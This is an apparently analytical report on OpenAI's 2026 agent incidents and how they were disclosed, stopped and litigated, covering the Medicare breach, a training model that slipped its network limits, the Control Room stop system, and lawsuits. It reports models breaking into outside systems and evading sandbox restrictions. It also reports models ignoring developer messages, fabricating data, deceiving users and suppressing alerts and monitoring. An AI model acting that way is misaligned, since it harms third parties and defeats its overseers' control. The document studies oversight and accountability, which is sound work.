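Some secrecy made sense in those two weeks, until the agency had closed the weakness. Government staff also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Albanese made the breach public from New York, where he was attending the UN General Assembly. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) appeared at 07:14 on 24 September, eastern Australian time, which was the afternoon of 23 September in New York.

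### What Altman and the board knew

Sam Altman knew of the breach by the time he spoke to Albanese by phone, shortly before the announcement. It is unclear how much earlier he knew. If he knew in August, he could have called a minister but did not. It is also possible that he learned only in September, after his staff had spent weeks deciding without him how to tell a foreign government about the break-in.

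The evidence slightly favours the second possibility. OpenAI's security team wrote the email, and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, later said staff had treated the matter as a technical one. Somebody may still have told Altman. He declined to appear before the parliamentary committee on AI when it met in Sydney on 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Kwon went in his place, so the committee's members could not ask Altman.

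There is no public evidence that OpenAI told its board or the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) before it told Australia. OpenAI had said the SSC was overseeing its review of the Hugging Face breach, and the Medicare case was found in the wider search that followed, so the committee had reason to ask about the findings. But directors can oversee a review without seeing each finding as it comes in.

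### OpenAI's explanation

Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had delayed because "we wanted to understand more of the facts" before speaking to those affected. This reason has some merit, because a company that reports a break-in and then withdraws the report wastes its victim's time and may alarm people needlessly. OpenAI's email described precisely what the model had read and written, which gave Services Australia specific claims to check.

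Still, the agency did not need most of those facts to start protecting itself. It could have taken the portal offline after a one-sentence warning. It also held evidence that OpenAI lacked, such as its own server records, so the two could have established the facts faster together. Kwon accepted this, saying that the response "was not good enough" and that OpenAI had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information".

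Asked why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers, he said staff "were thinking about this as a technical situation" and wanted to reach their technical counterparts, KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports. Outside researchers often report website weaknesses to an inbox like the one OpenAI used, and the people who read it can arrange a repair. But OpenAI was reporting its own intrusion. A government that learns of one also has to consider whether the company broke the law, whether its agents entered other systems, and what to tell the public. A website's security staff cannot decide those things.

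Australian politicians objected to both the delay and the channel. Albanese said OpenAI took "way too long" and that the manner of the notification was also unacceptable. He singled out the use of a public mailbox (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*). Jo Briskey, the Labor MP who chairs the committee, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". Their complaint about the channel is fair but incomplete, because the government's own staff took longer to pass the news to the prime minister's office than to find the email.

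Kwon promised OpenAI would now notify affected parties even before it fully understood an incident, keep them updated, and make sure several parts of a government were told. The company was extending its review of agents' activity back to November 2025. It had also begun monitoring models in real time during training tests, with an alarm that went off if they used the internet in ways they were not meant to. In September, OpenAI had announced a framework for disclosing such incidents.

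There was already one case to judge these promises by. In the week before the hearing, OpenAI disclosed another incident, involving the New South Wales national parks and wildlife service (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) relays the details from the Guardian). Kwon said OpenAI had alerted the state government within 48 hours. That is much faster than 83 days, although OpenAI was then under more pressure from Australia than ever before. In the test case, a 48-hour delay would still mean that the hospital heard on Monday about an attack that began on Saturday.

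### What a working channel would have needed

The email of 10 September contained most of the important facts. It failed because of where OpenAI sent it, what OpenAI called it and when it arrived, all of which would have been easy to fix.

OpenAI needed to know which official was responsible for receiving such a warning, and which deputy covered nights and holidays. The National Cyber Security Coordinator was an obvious candidate. A company whose agents may have touched 100 organisations cannot keep a current contact at every one, but it can keep one for each national government and ask that person to find the right agency. The government has to choose the official and give AI companies the phone number.

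The message also needed a severity label. OpenAI described the subject as a "security vulnerability", and four days later the agency's head of information security used the same word when giving other executives "an initial heads-up" about "a potential vulnerability". Both descriptions were accurate, but they made a break-in that had already happened sound like a weakness that someone might exploit. A first line such as "our AI system entered your server without permission on 19 June" would have been much harder to leave until Monday. Severity labels will matter more if OpenAI keeps its promise to report on partial information, because agencies will receive more warnings, some of them mistaken.

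OpenAI's staff should also have telephoned. The email arrived at 02:42 in Canberra, which was 09:42 in San Francisco. If they had called that afternoon, San Francisco time, they would have reached Australian officials at the start of the working day on Thursday, more than a day before anyone read the email. They might have reached someone even sooner, because Services Australia has a cybersecurity operations centre that is staffed around the clock. A call also lets the caller confirm that the message has been understood, which an unanswered email does not.

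The delay did little damage here, because the data was harmless and the agent had finished its work in June. But if the engineer in the test case sent a warning to a similar inbox at 02:00 on a Saturday, the hospital's staff might not receive it all weekend.

### The taskforce, the review and the planned law

When Albanese announced the breach, he also set up a taskforce to review how the government handles cyber incidents involving AI and to consider whether OpenAI had committed a crime. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led the resulting "rapid review". According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the department worked with the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the AI Safety Institute, the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's Office of AI and Services Australia.

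On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them, but it did not release the findings. Several reviewers came from bodies whose own role in the delay needed examining, including the agency that had missed the email. They may have been frank about that role, but without the findings, outsiders can judge only from the tabled messages, which the government released at a senator's request.

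The third recommendation is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", covering misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by AI agents, among other things. The government would only have to consider such reporting, so nobody is committed to a deadline. But the proposed scope is much wider than that of California's SB 53, which would probably not have covered the Medicare breach because nobody was hurt.

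The government went further the same day. Albanese announced that AI companies operating in Australia would have to follow "mandatory" safeguards, enforced by a new regulator, The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports. The law firm Piper Alderman summarises the plan in *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Developers of the most advanced models would have to:

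- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks;
- allow independent evaluation of their models;
- notify the government of incidents rapidly;
- publish and maintain safety frameworks;
- respond to new standards and rules as the technology changes.

These are still proposals. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, expects legislation in early 2027. The government has not specified the penalties or decided which companies the law will cover or when it will start. The announcement also left open whether "rapidly" means an hour or a fortnight, and whom a company should call.

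OpenAI and Anthropic both told the parliamentary committee that they would welcome mandatory reporting. Kwon said it would set "clear expectations", whereas OpenAI had been trying to invent a standard for its own voluntary notices. However, a company can report only what it can see. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no case of its models accessing Australian government systems without authorisation. He could not say whether customers had used the models on those systems, because Anthropic keeps no data for some customers.

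The government wants companies to report incidents early, but it may also want to prosecute them. The review asked officials to consider a new offence of failing to prevent harm, which could apply to a developer that neglected reasonable precautions and whose model then did damage. The threat of prosecution might make companies more careful with their agents, but it would also give them a strong legal reason to delay any notice until they knew exactly what they would be admitting. OpenAI spent 29 days establishing facts even without such a law. The review therefore also recommended exploring protections for those who report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. Piper Alderman points out that the November announcement did not include limits on how the government may use what companies report.

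## The September 2026 training incident and OpenAI's new stop procedure

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training got around the company's internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alert about 15 minutes later, and a staff member began reviewing it within three minutes. The model then kept running for about two and a half hours. The incident was an early test of the procedures OpenAI had been tightening since the Hugging Face breach.

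### The disclosure process of 16 September

On 5 September, after the discovery that its agents had filled a dormant wiki with posts, OpenAI promised a procedure for making its models' misbehaviour public. It announced the procedure four days before the incident.

OpenAI disclosed six more incidents along with the procedure (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In one, an unreleased model wrote itself instructions to ignore messages from its developers. In another, a model searched public code for leaked access keys, then made up earnings data when it couldn't find the real figures. The earliest incident was from October 2025. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, said that the industry had no explicit disclosure standards and that the company was acting voluntarily.

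Chen's claim is mostly right for incidents like these. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that OpenAI has signed the EU's Code of Practice, which does set reporting deadlines. But reports under the Code go to authorities, not the public, and a wiki full of agents' posts doesn't fit neatly into any of the Code's categories. OpenAI's procedure can cover misbehaviour that harmed nobody and that no law requires the company to report.

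Any employee can flag a suspected case. The safety and alignment teams review it, and the case goes onto one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish cases that are "ready for disclosure" within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. Cases that need a larger investigation take longer, and Fried and Sabin give no target for them.

The tracks reflect how much investigation a case needs, not how dangerous it was. This is reasonable for deciding when to publish, but awkward because OpenAI expects the slowest track to apply mainly to complex cases involving third parties, which are the most likely to have victims. The Medicare breach would probably have been on the slowest track. OpenAI may issue an initial notice before it finishes investigating, but it doesn't have to.

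It is also unclear when the six or 12 days begin. They could start when an employee flags the case, or only when the reviewers choose a track. If they start when the reviewers choose a track, the reviewers could take a month to choose one and OpenAI could still meet its target. The EU's deadlines are clearer because they run from when the company becomes aware of the incident.

The procedure that Fried and Sabin describe has no step for telling the board or a government. If colleagues overrule an employee who thinks OpenAI should disclose an incident, the employee can take the matter to senior leadership. According to MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026), OpenAI had said earlier in the month that it was working with "dozens of government regulatory agencies worldwide" on these issues. That work doesn't oblige anyone to contact an agency during an emergency.

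If the engineer in the test case flagged the hospital attack that Saturday, OpenAI would have nine days to publish an account of it even on the fastest track, because weekends don't count. That is quick for a complicated incident, but the hospital would need to be warned some other way.

### Two and a half hours

The model's task in September was harmless. It had to identify a person who had published a blog post, using clues and a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the network restrictions and used it to question an outside chatbot. After a test question about the capital of France, it sent 18 more, four of which asked for ways to reach more of the internet.

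The software that monitors models in training worked fairly well. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* gives the times of the alert and the review. Both came much faster than in July, when Hugging Face announced the intrusion before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents.

The response was much slower. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the training run should have stopped automatically but didn't, which confused staff about whether it should have been stopped at all. Because it was still running, they may have thought the software had rated the alert less serious. Somebody stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert.

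A rule OpenAI introduced in August gave responders 30 minutes to dismiss a severe alert or pause the activity. If the rule covered this alert, staff missed the deadline by about two hours. If it didn't, OpenAI had rated the alert's severity too low, given that the model had reached the internet from a sealed environment.

There is some evidence that severity ratings were a problem. Mediafax reports that OpenAI found other cases in which agents had reached outside services by the same kind of route, and that the monitoring software had not given all of them the expected severity rating. In some cases, an agent's failure to get the information it was seeking had counted as a sign that it had failed to get out, even though it had contacted outside services. The security gap matters more than the agent's aim, because an agent that gets nothing useful through the gap at first may later find a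 better way to use it.

### Who ordered the pause, and who ended it

OpenAI stopped the affected run and later paused all other training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models. The company wrote that "we" had "decided" to do this. It did not attribute the decision to Sam Altman, another executive, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) or the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

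The pause lasted about 11 days at most. OpenAI later said that it began on 20 September and that training resumed on 1 October, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). But OpenAI's first account described the wider pause as a later decision, so most of the training may have continued for some days after the incident. The pause was public by 27 September, which was within the six business days of the new disclosure process, however OpenAI counts them.

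OpenAI required itself to confirm that it had closed the gap, and to carry out more attacks on its own defences, before ending the pause. It also abandoned the model involved, even though the training had correctly penalised the behaviour. Abandoning an expensive model is a stronger response than pausing, because OpenAI could not recover the cost by waiting.

OpenAI attacked its own systems by having teams of AI agents look for weaknesses. It says the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. They did find previously unknown software flaws and ways out of the virtual machines meant to contain them. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that they also found vulnerabilities in almost every service OpenAI had kept connected for purposes such as logging and authentication.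 OpenAI says it used the findings to strengthen its defences before restarting training, and it now trains its most capable models without live internet access.

These are substantial reasons for a restart, but they all come from OpenAI, which wanted to restart. OpenAI explained them in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, 22 days after training resumed. In its statement of the same day, OpenAI did not identify who approved the restart, although it had promised in August to clarify who holds that power.

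OpenAI has begun to require more written justification for training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published during the pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any training run of this kind. A safety case is an organised argument, with evidence, that an activity is safe enough. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI also had a safety case for the September run, which assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that the monitors would catch it if it did. The first assumption was false, and the later review cast doubt on the second.

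### Control Room

On 9 November OpenAI announced a system for stopping models across its research computers. OpenAI's *Control Room* promises that a model will stop producing output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how each research job registers with Control Room and receives an identification number. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission. A stop order removes that permission, but it can take up to 35 seconds to work because the software stores recent permissions instead of looking them up each time. OpenAI wants to reduce this delay to zero. A job that uses AI agents must also have an approved safety case.

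If Control Room itself breaks down, every request is refused until it works again, a design engineers call "fail-closed". The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that it already applied to research on the most advanced models in November and that OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest within days. A fault in this one system could halt all of the company's research, but the design removes the temptation to keep working while the safety system is down.

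Control Room should solve one problem from July, when OpenAI needed ten days to find and shut down every version of the models involved. Its central register makes copies much easier to find, as long as no one runs a model outside it. OpenAI says it constantly checks for unregistered models.

Control Room does less to address the delay in September. The 35 seconds begin only when somebody gives the order to stop, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* stresses, and on 20 September almost all the time passed before anyone did. Either a researcher or the monitoring software can give the order. If the software had given it at the moment of its alert, the model would have stopped after about 16 minutes instead of nearly three hours. But OpenAI had expected an automatic stop in September too. Control Room should be more dependable because it acts on the software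 that runs the model and doesn't rely on each research program to shut itself down, though it is unclear whether that would have prevented the September failure.

Raj and The Insider explain how Control Room halts a job but do not identify who may let it resume. A researcher who has lost a day's work to a false alarm has a strong incentive to restart the job, so should not be the one to decide. Letting the same researcher register the work as a new job under the old safety case would also defeat the purpose of the stop.

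In the test case, the engineer could probably use Control Room, because the hospital attack began in a test of an unreleased model. Within 35 seconds, the model would be unable to plan anything further. But any program it had already planted in the hospital's network would keep running, and Control Room cannot remove it. The system covers only research, and OpenAI says it has separate ways to take down models it has released to customers.

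### Testing the new safeguards

CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published independent test results for Control Room, or figures on how often staff have used it and how many stops were false alarms. The public therefore has to rely on the company's own tests.

One of these was the replay of the July incident under newer monitoring software, which by OpenAI's account would have raised the alarm more than a day early. This is useful evidence that the software can recognise that kind of behaviour. But OpenAI already knew what the agents had done when it ran the replay, and a replay can't show what staff would have done with the alert. Staff received an alert on 27 June and let the test continue. The September incident is better evidence about both detection and the human response because nobody knew it was coming. Detection worked well, but the human response was poor. Alerts can also fail to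 arrive, as in October, when an agent failed to send an internal safety alert.

### The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

While training was paused, OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. Nobody outside the company depended on the model yet, so OpenAI would lose only sales and some prestige by taking its time. It cancelled the release a day before its annual developer conference, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

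The model gave up less often on hard tasks, but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it still fell short of the company's standards for staying within its authorised scope and telling users clearly what work it had done. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the earlier model. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) relays a similar explanation from The New York Times.

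OpenAI deserves credit for this decision, though it had other reasons to be careful, since a release that went wrong would have been unusually damaging at the time. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* mentions a Senate hearing on rogue AI due the same week, and a request by Florida's attorney general for an injunction to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks.

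There is no public sign that the SSC took part in the cancellation. None of these four reports mentions the committee, although OpenAI had readily mentioned its oversight of the Hugging Face review. Jain, who works for management, gave the reasons for the cancellation. The committee may have pressed for it in private, but management more likely decided first. The SSC can halt a release, but it doesn't need to if management has already decided not to release the model.

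If the SSC hears about a model only when management proposes to release it, the directors might not learn during training that the model deceives people more than its predecessor did. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI plans to keep the underlying model and train it further. Increased deception is a concern during training too, especially at a company whose models have escaped from training.

### What faster stopping leaves for the board

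Directors cannot do anything useful within 35 seconds and should not have to. Control Room lets the engineer or the software stop the model without the SSC's members, so it matters less whether they answer the phone at night.

Automatic stops make the rules that directors approve beforehand more important. Someone has to decide which alerts stop a job automatically and how many false alarms the company will tolerate. Every false alarm takes up researchers' time, so they will probably press for looser settings, and a series of small, reasonable changes could leave a system that rarely stops anything. Directors don't have the expertise to choose the settings themselves, but they could require management to tell them whenever it loosens one, and to report monthly how many stops the system made and how many staff lifted.

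The directors could also have a say in restarts. Most stops will concern a single job and are too minor for a board, but a pause across all of a company's most capable models is serious enough to involve one. OpenAI had two such pauses in three months, and the September one lasted long enough for the SSC to meet several times. Requiring the committee's consent to end such a pause would make a named group of people responsible for the decision to restart.

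The rule might make executives hesitate to pause in the first place, because they would need permission to restart. Not pausing at all is worse than restarting a little early. The SSC could reduce that risk by promising to answer within a day or two of receiving the evidence, which its members could do by telephone.

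## California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents. Bonta had approved the company's restructuring a year earlier. If the case goes ahead, his lawyers can demand internal records and question executives under oath. This evidence could clarify much of what OpenAI has left unclear about who knew what before the breach.

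The state makes two claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second is public nuisance, which covers conduct that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. Bonta argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value.

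California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged conduct, give up any profits from it and pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure test environments. Press reports mention no demand for rules on who can stop a model or how soon directors must hear about an incident.

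California is suing the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group and 100 unnamed "Does", placeholders for defendants it may add later. No court had ruled on the allegations when the first reports appeared. Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* covers Bonta's 22 November newsletter, in which he announced no further step in the case.

### The 80 incidents

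California Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face breach "only one of 80 known incidents", CBS News reported. The number comes from OpenAI, which, according to Bonta's complaint, recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". IBTimes UK points out that these are cases OpenAI reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta's office blurred the difference by calling the breach "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

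Neither the complaint's opening pages nor the press coverage gives the period the count covers or explains what OpenAI counted as losing control. In October OpenAI said it was extending its review of agents' activity back to November 2025, so the figure may cover about a year, but that is a guess. The count is also a poor guide to severity, because the Hugging Face breach, which involved about 700 agents, apparently counts once, and an agent that reached the internet for a minute and did nothing might too.

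IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents by the time of the lawsuit. That leaves more than 50 it had not publicly reported. Some may be trivial, and others may still be going through the company's disclosure process. Outsiders can't tell because, according to Bonta's office, OpenAI has not answered the state's detailed questions about them.

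SB 53 covers a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, so OpenAI could have admitted to 80 incidents that caused neither without having to report any of them to the state.

### The dispute over information

In early September, just after opening a formal investigation, Bonta told Politico that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). This suggests that he learned of the breach early, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI told him. At the end of the month he served a subpoena, a legal demand for information, which his office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

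The California Attorney General sued about seven weeks later, and his complaint accuses OpenAI of stonewalling. By his account, the company had sent him only public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Internal messages would be more useful, because emails to Hugging Face or Australia can show when OpenAI contacted them but not when Sam Altman or the directors first heard.

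OpenAI has a partial excuse, because seven weeks is not long to collect and check records on more than 80 incidents, and companies routinely withhold documents that their lawyers consider confidential. But OpenAI had already counted the incidents, so it is harder to see why it could not provide a basic list with dates and a sentence on each.

The lawsuit could also make companies more guarded. OpenAI told the state about the 80 incidents, and the number soon appeared in a complaint against it. Another developer's lawyers might conclude that it is safer not to count such incidents. But a company that gives a regulator a total and then refuses to give the details should expect the regulator to pursue the matter.

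### What the complaint alleges about escalation

The complaint opens with allegations against OpenAI as a whole. Bonta alleges that the company failed to follow its own internal policies, and he blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety. In the opening pages, he doesn't identify an executive who received a warning or a director who should have received one. The caption and opening pages don't mention the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), SB 53 or the 2025 agreement between OpenAI and the attorney general, and they contain no allegation that OpenAI filed a report to the state late or failed to file one.

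A late-reporting claim over the Hugging Face breach would be difficult anyway, because a state official had already told legislators that the breach fell below SB 53's threshold. The allegation about internal policies may be more promising. SB 53 penalises large developers that break their own published safety frameworks. If the policies Bonta means include OpenAI's published framework, the state could use the law without proving that anyone was hurt.

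California Attorney General Bonta says OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. In its August technical report, however, OpenAI credited its own responders with making the connection on 20 July. OpenAI may have told the state something different in private, or the complaint may condense the sequence of events, since Hugging Face had publicly announced the intrusion on 16 July. The difference matters because a company that finds its own mistake has at least some working means of detection.

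The complaint also describes agents attacking foreign government databases "storing sensitive health information". If this refers to the Australian Medicare portal, the description sounds worse than what is known of that breach. The available evidence pointed to no loss of personal data.

Bonta also quotes "current and former employees" as saying there is a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control in the very near term. The words closely match what Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in September on joining the Foundation's board. If he is the source, the state is using a director's words against the Foundation. His statement shows that the board now has a member who takes the danger seriously, but it doesn't show what the directors knew in July.

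### What the state would have to prove

The claim about misleading statements looks like the stronger of the two. The state would have to show that OpenAI made statements likely to deceive the public, but not that it meant to deceive anyone or that a customer lost money. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its tests under strict control and constant oversight. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that after the breach the company admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. If the assurances were as firm as Bonta suggests, OpenAI will find it hard to reconcile them with that admission.

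OpenAI could reply that its promises were general, or that they described the safeguards on released products, not those on research tests. It could add that people don't choose ChatGPT because of how OpenAI runs its test environments. Much will depend on the exact wording of each statement.

The state could also argue that the break-ins were unlawful in themselves. OpenAI's best answer is that computer-crime laws generally require someone to act knowingly, and nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. In August the company wrote of "dangerous actions that no human directed". Bonta rejected this reasoning at his press conference, saying that OpenAI was responsible and could not shift that responsibility to machines. He is right that a company should answer for software it chooses to run. But carelessness is easier to prove than a knowing intrusion, so the state may do better to argue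 that OpenAI was careless.

For the nuisance claim, the state would have to show that the testing interfered substantially and unreasonably with a right that the public shares. The harm so far makes this difficult. Hugging Face is a single company, and it said the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets apparently linked to hacking tests, according to IBTimes UK. Bonta therefore relies heavily on possible future harm. NPR reports that he raised concerns about attacks on power grids, emergency infrastructure, hospital systems and financial institutions. A court can act against a threatened nuisance, so the state wouldn't have to wait for a patient to be hurt, as it usually would under SB 53, but it would have to show that the threat was real.

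Whether the attack was foreseeable will matter to both sides. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable", while OpenAI called it a "warning shot". The alerts in May, June and early July support Bonta's view, because by then OpenAI knew that its agents were getting out. But they don't establish that anyone expected an attack on another company.

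OpenAI can also argue that court orders are unnecessary because it has already fixed much of what went wrong. It has cut its most capable models off from the live internet during training and built a system for stopping research jobs. In the week of the lawsuit it also announced assessments by outside evaluators, who are to get access to source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Bonta replies that earlier fixes failed. He cites the training run of 20 September, which staff were slow to stop, and, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI's October report that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

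The penalties are unlikely to worry OpenAI if the court counts violations by incident. Eighty violations, at $2,500 per violation for each of two defendants, would come to $400,000. The total could be far larger if the court counted each misleading statement, or each person who saw one, as a separate violation. The bigger risks for OpenAI are the release of its internal records and a court order controlling how it tests models.

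### OpenAI's public response

OpenAI's spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address misaligned activity by its models. He pointed to its technical report, the independent report and its stronger safeguards, and promised to keep working with the attorney general. The effort has been extensive, and OpenAI has published far more about its agents than SB 53 required, but "transparent" is more doubtful because the company has not made most of the 80 incidents public.

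Pusateri's complaint that the lawsuit singles out OpenAI is a weak legal defence, because an attorney general can sue one company without suing its competitors. The complaint has some merit as a point about fairness, since other developers' models also broke into outside systems.

Four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen, have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Their examples include an Anthropic model that submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police. The groups rely on the same law as the attorney general, but private plaintiffs generally have to show that they lost money or property, while the attorney general does not. Their case covers more companies than the state's, but this requirement may make it easier to dismiss.

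### Three kinds of power

Bonta has at least three kinds of legal power over OpenAI, and they suit different problems.

| | Consumer and nuisance law | SB 53 | Charity law and the 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state must show | Unlawful, unfair or misleading conduct, or a danger to the public | A missed report or another breach of the law, such as ignoring a published framework | Misuse of charitable assets or a breach of the agreement |
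| Must someone be hurt first? | No | Usually, before an incident is reportable | No |
| Main remedy | Court orders, repayment, $2,500 per violation | Up to $1 million per violation | Orders that protect the charity's purpose or enforce the agreement |
| Named in the complaint's caption or opening? | Yes | No | No |

To enforce SB 53's reporting duty, the state checks whether an event counted as a reportable incident and whether the company reported it on time. The duty gives the state little power over bad decisions that caused no such incident.

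The attorney general's power over charities reaches further into how an organisation governs itself. San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust* explains that California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state and can investigate how a charity uses them. The petition argues that this power covers OpenAI's nonprofit, though it was incorporated elsewhere, because it built up its assets and does most of its work in California. Bonta could use the power to investigate whether the OpenAI Foundation's directors protected its mission and, as part of that, what the SSC did in June and July. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California civic groups, has urged him to revisit the 2025 agreement.

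He has made the Foundation a defendant, but that doesn't make this a charity-law case. The Foundation could argue that the company ran the tests without its involvement, and it could cite Bret Taylor's testimony that safety is the company's job. The state could answer that the Foundation appoints the company's directors and that its committee, the SSC, can demand safety measures. The more convincingly the Foundation shows that the SSC oversees safety, the easier it becomes to hold the Foundation responsible when safety fails.

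None of these powers would help much during an emergency. Even if the engineer in the test case called Bonta's office at 02:00, Bonta's lawyers would need to find a judge before they could compel OpenAI to do anything, and the engineer should have stopped the model by then.

### Warnings from employees

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR. UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years*, which relays an NDTV report based on five unnamed sources, suggests that employees warned management and the board about weak internal security even before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 and got little response. Some came away believing that management cared more about competing with Google and Anthropic.

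The warnings concerned stolen secrets rather than escaping models. OpenAI kept most of its code in one large repository, where employees could see technical details of projects they did not work on, and some feared that a foreign government could access it. OpenAI said that it stores its most sensitive work separately under strict controls and that the repository does not contain model weights. Still, the fear of insiders was plausible. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged a man who was then an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive meeting room. He has not been convicted.

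If the report is accurate, the old board received at least one kind of warning directly from staff, a year before it dismissed Altman. It is unclear which directors heard the warnings or what they did about them. Most of the old board left in 2023, and the new directors may not have learned what employees had told their predecessors. OpenAI eventually put more people on the problem. One source said that in August 2026 an executive reassigned a quarter of one division's engineers to security.

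### Federal inquiries and other states

On 4 August, before California sued, attorneys general from other states questioned OpenAI about the breach in the Iowa Attorney General's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026). The Associated Press reports that at least eight states were also suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged harm to children and adults, but those cases concern a released product rather than what happens inside the company during a test.

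The Senate and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) have also opened inquiries. A Senate committee can demand documents and question executives in public, but it cannot fine a company or order it to change its tests. The FTC enforces the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, so it could pursue developers nationwide on much the same theory as Bonta's first claim.

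## The White House Accord and federal contact points

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to have outsiders check their safety controls and to give the results to a committee of directors. The Accord is voluntary, sets no deadline for telling the directors, and includes no duty to warn a government.

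### The four commitments

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the main passages. Each company agrees to four "layers of controls and audits":

1. It monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
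2. It gives an internal team the job of checking that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. It works with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, who assesses the same controls.
4. It designates an independent committee of its board to oversee the controls and receive reports on them.

The promise about hacking is broader than California's definition of a critical safety incident, because it applies even if nobody is hurt. It would have covered the break-ins at Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal. But models from four of the six signatories had already entered outsiders' systems that year, so what a company does when its controls fail matters more than the promise.

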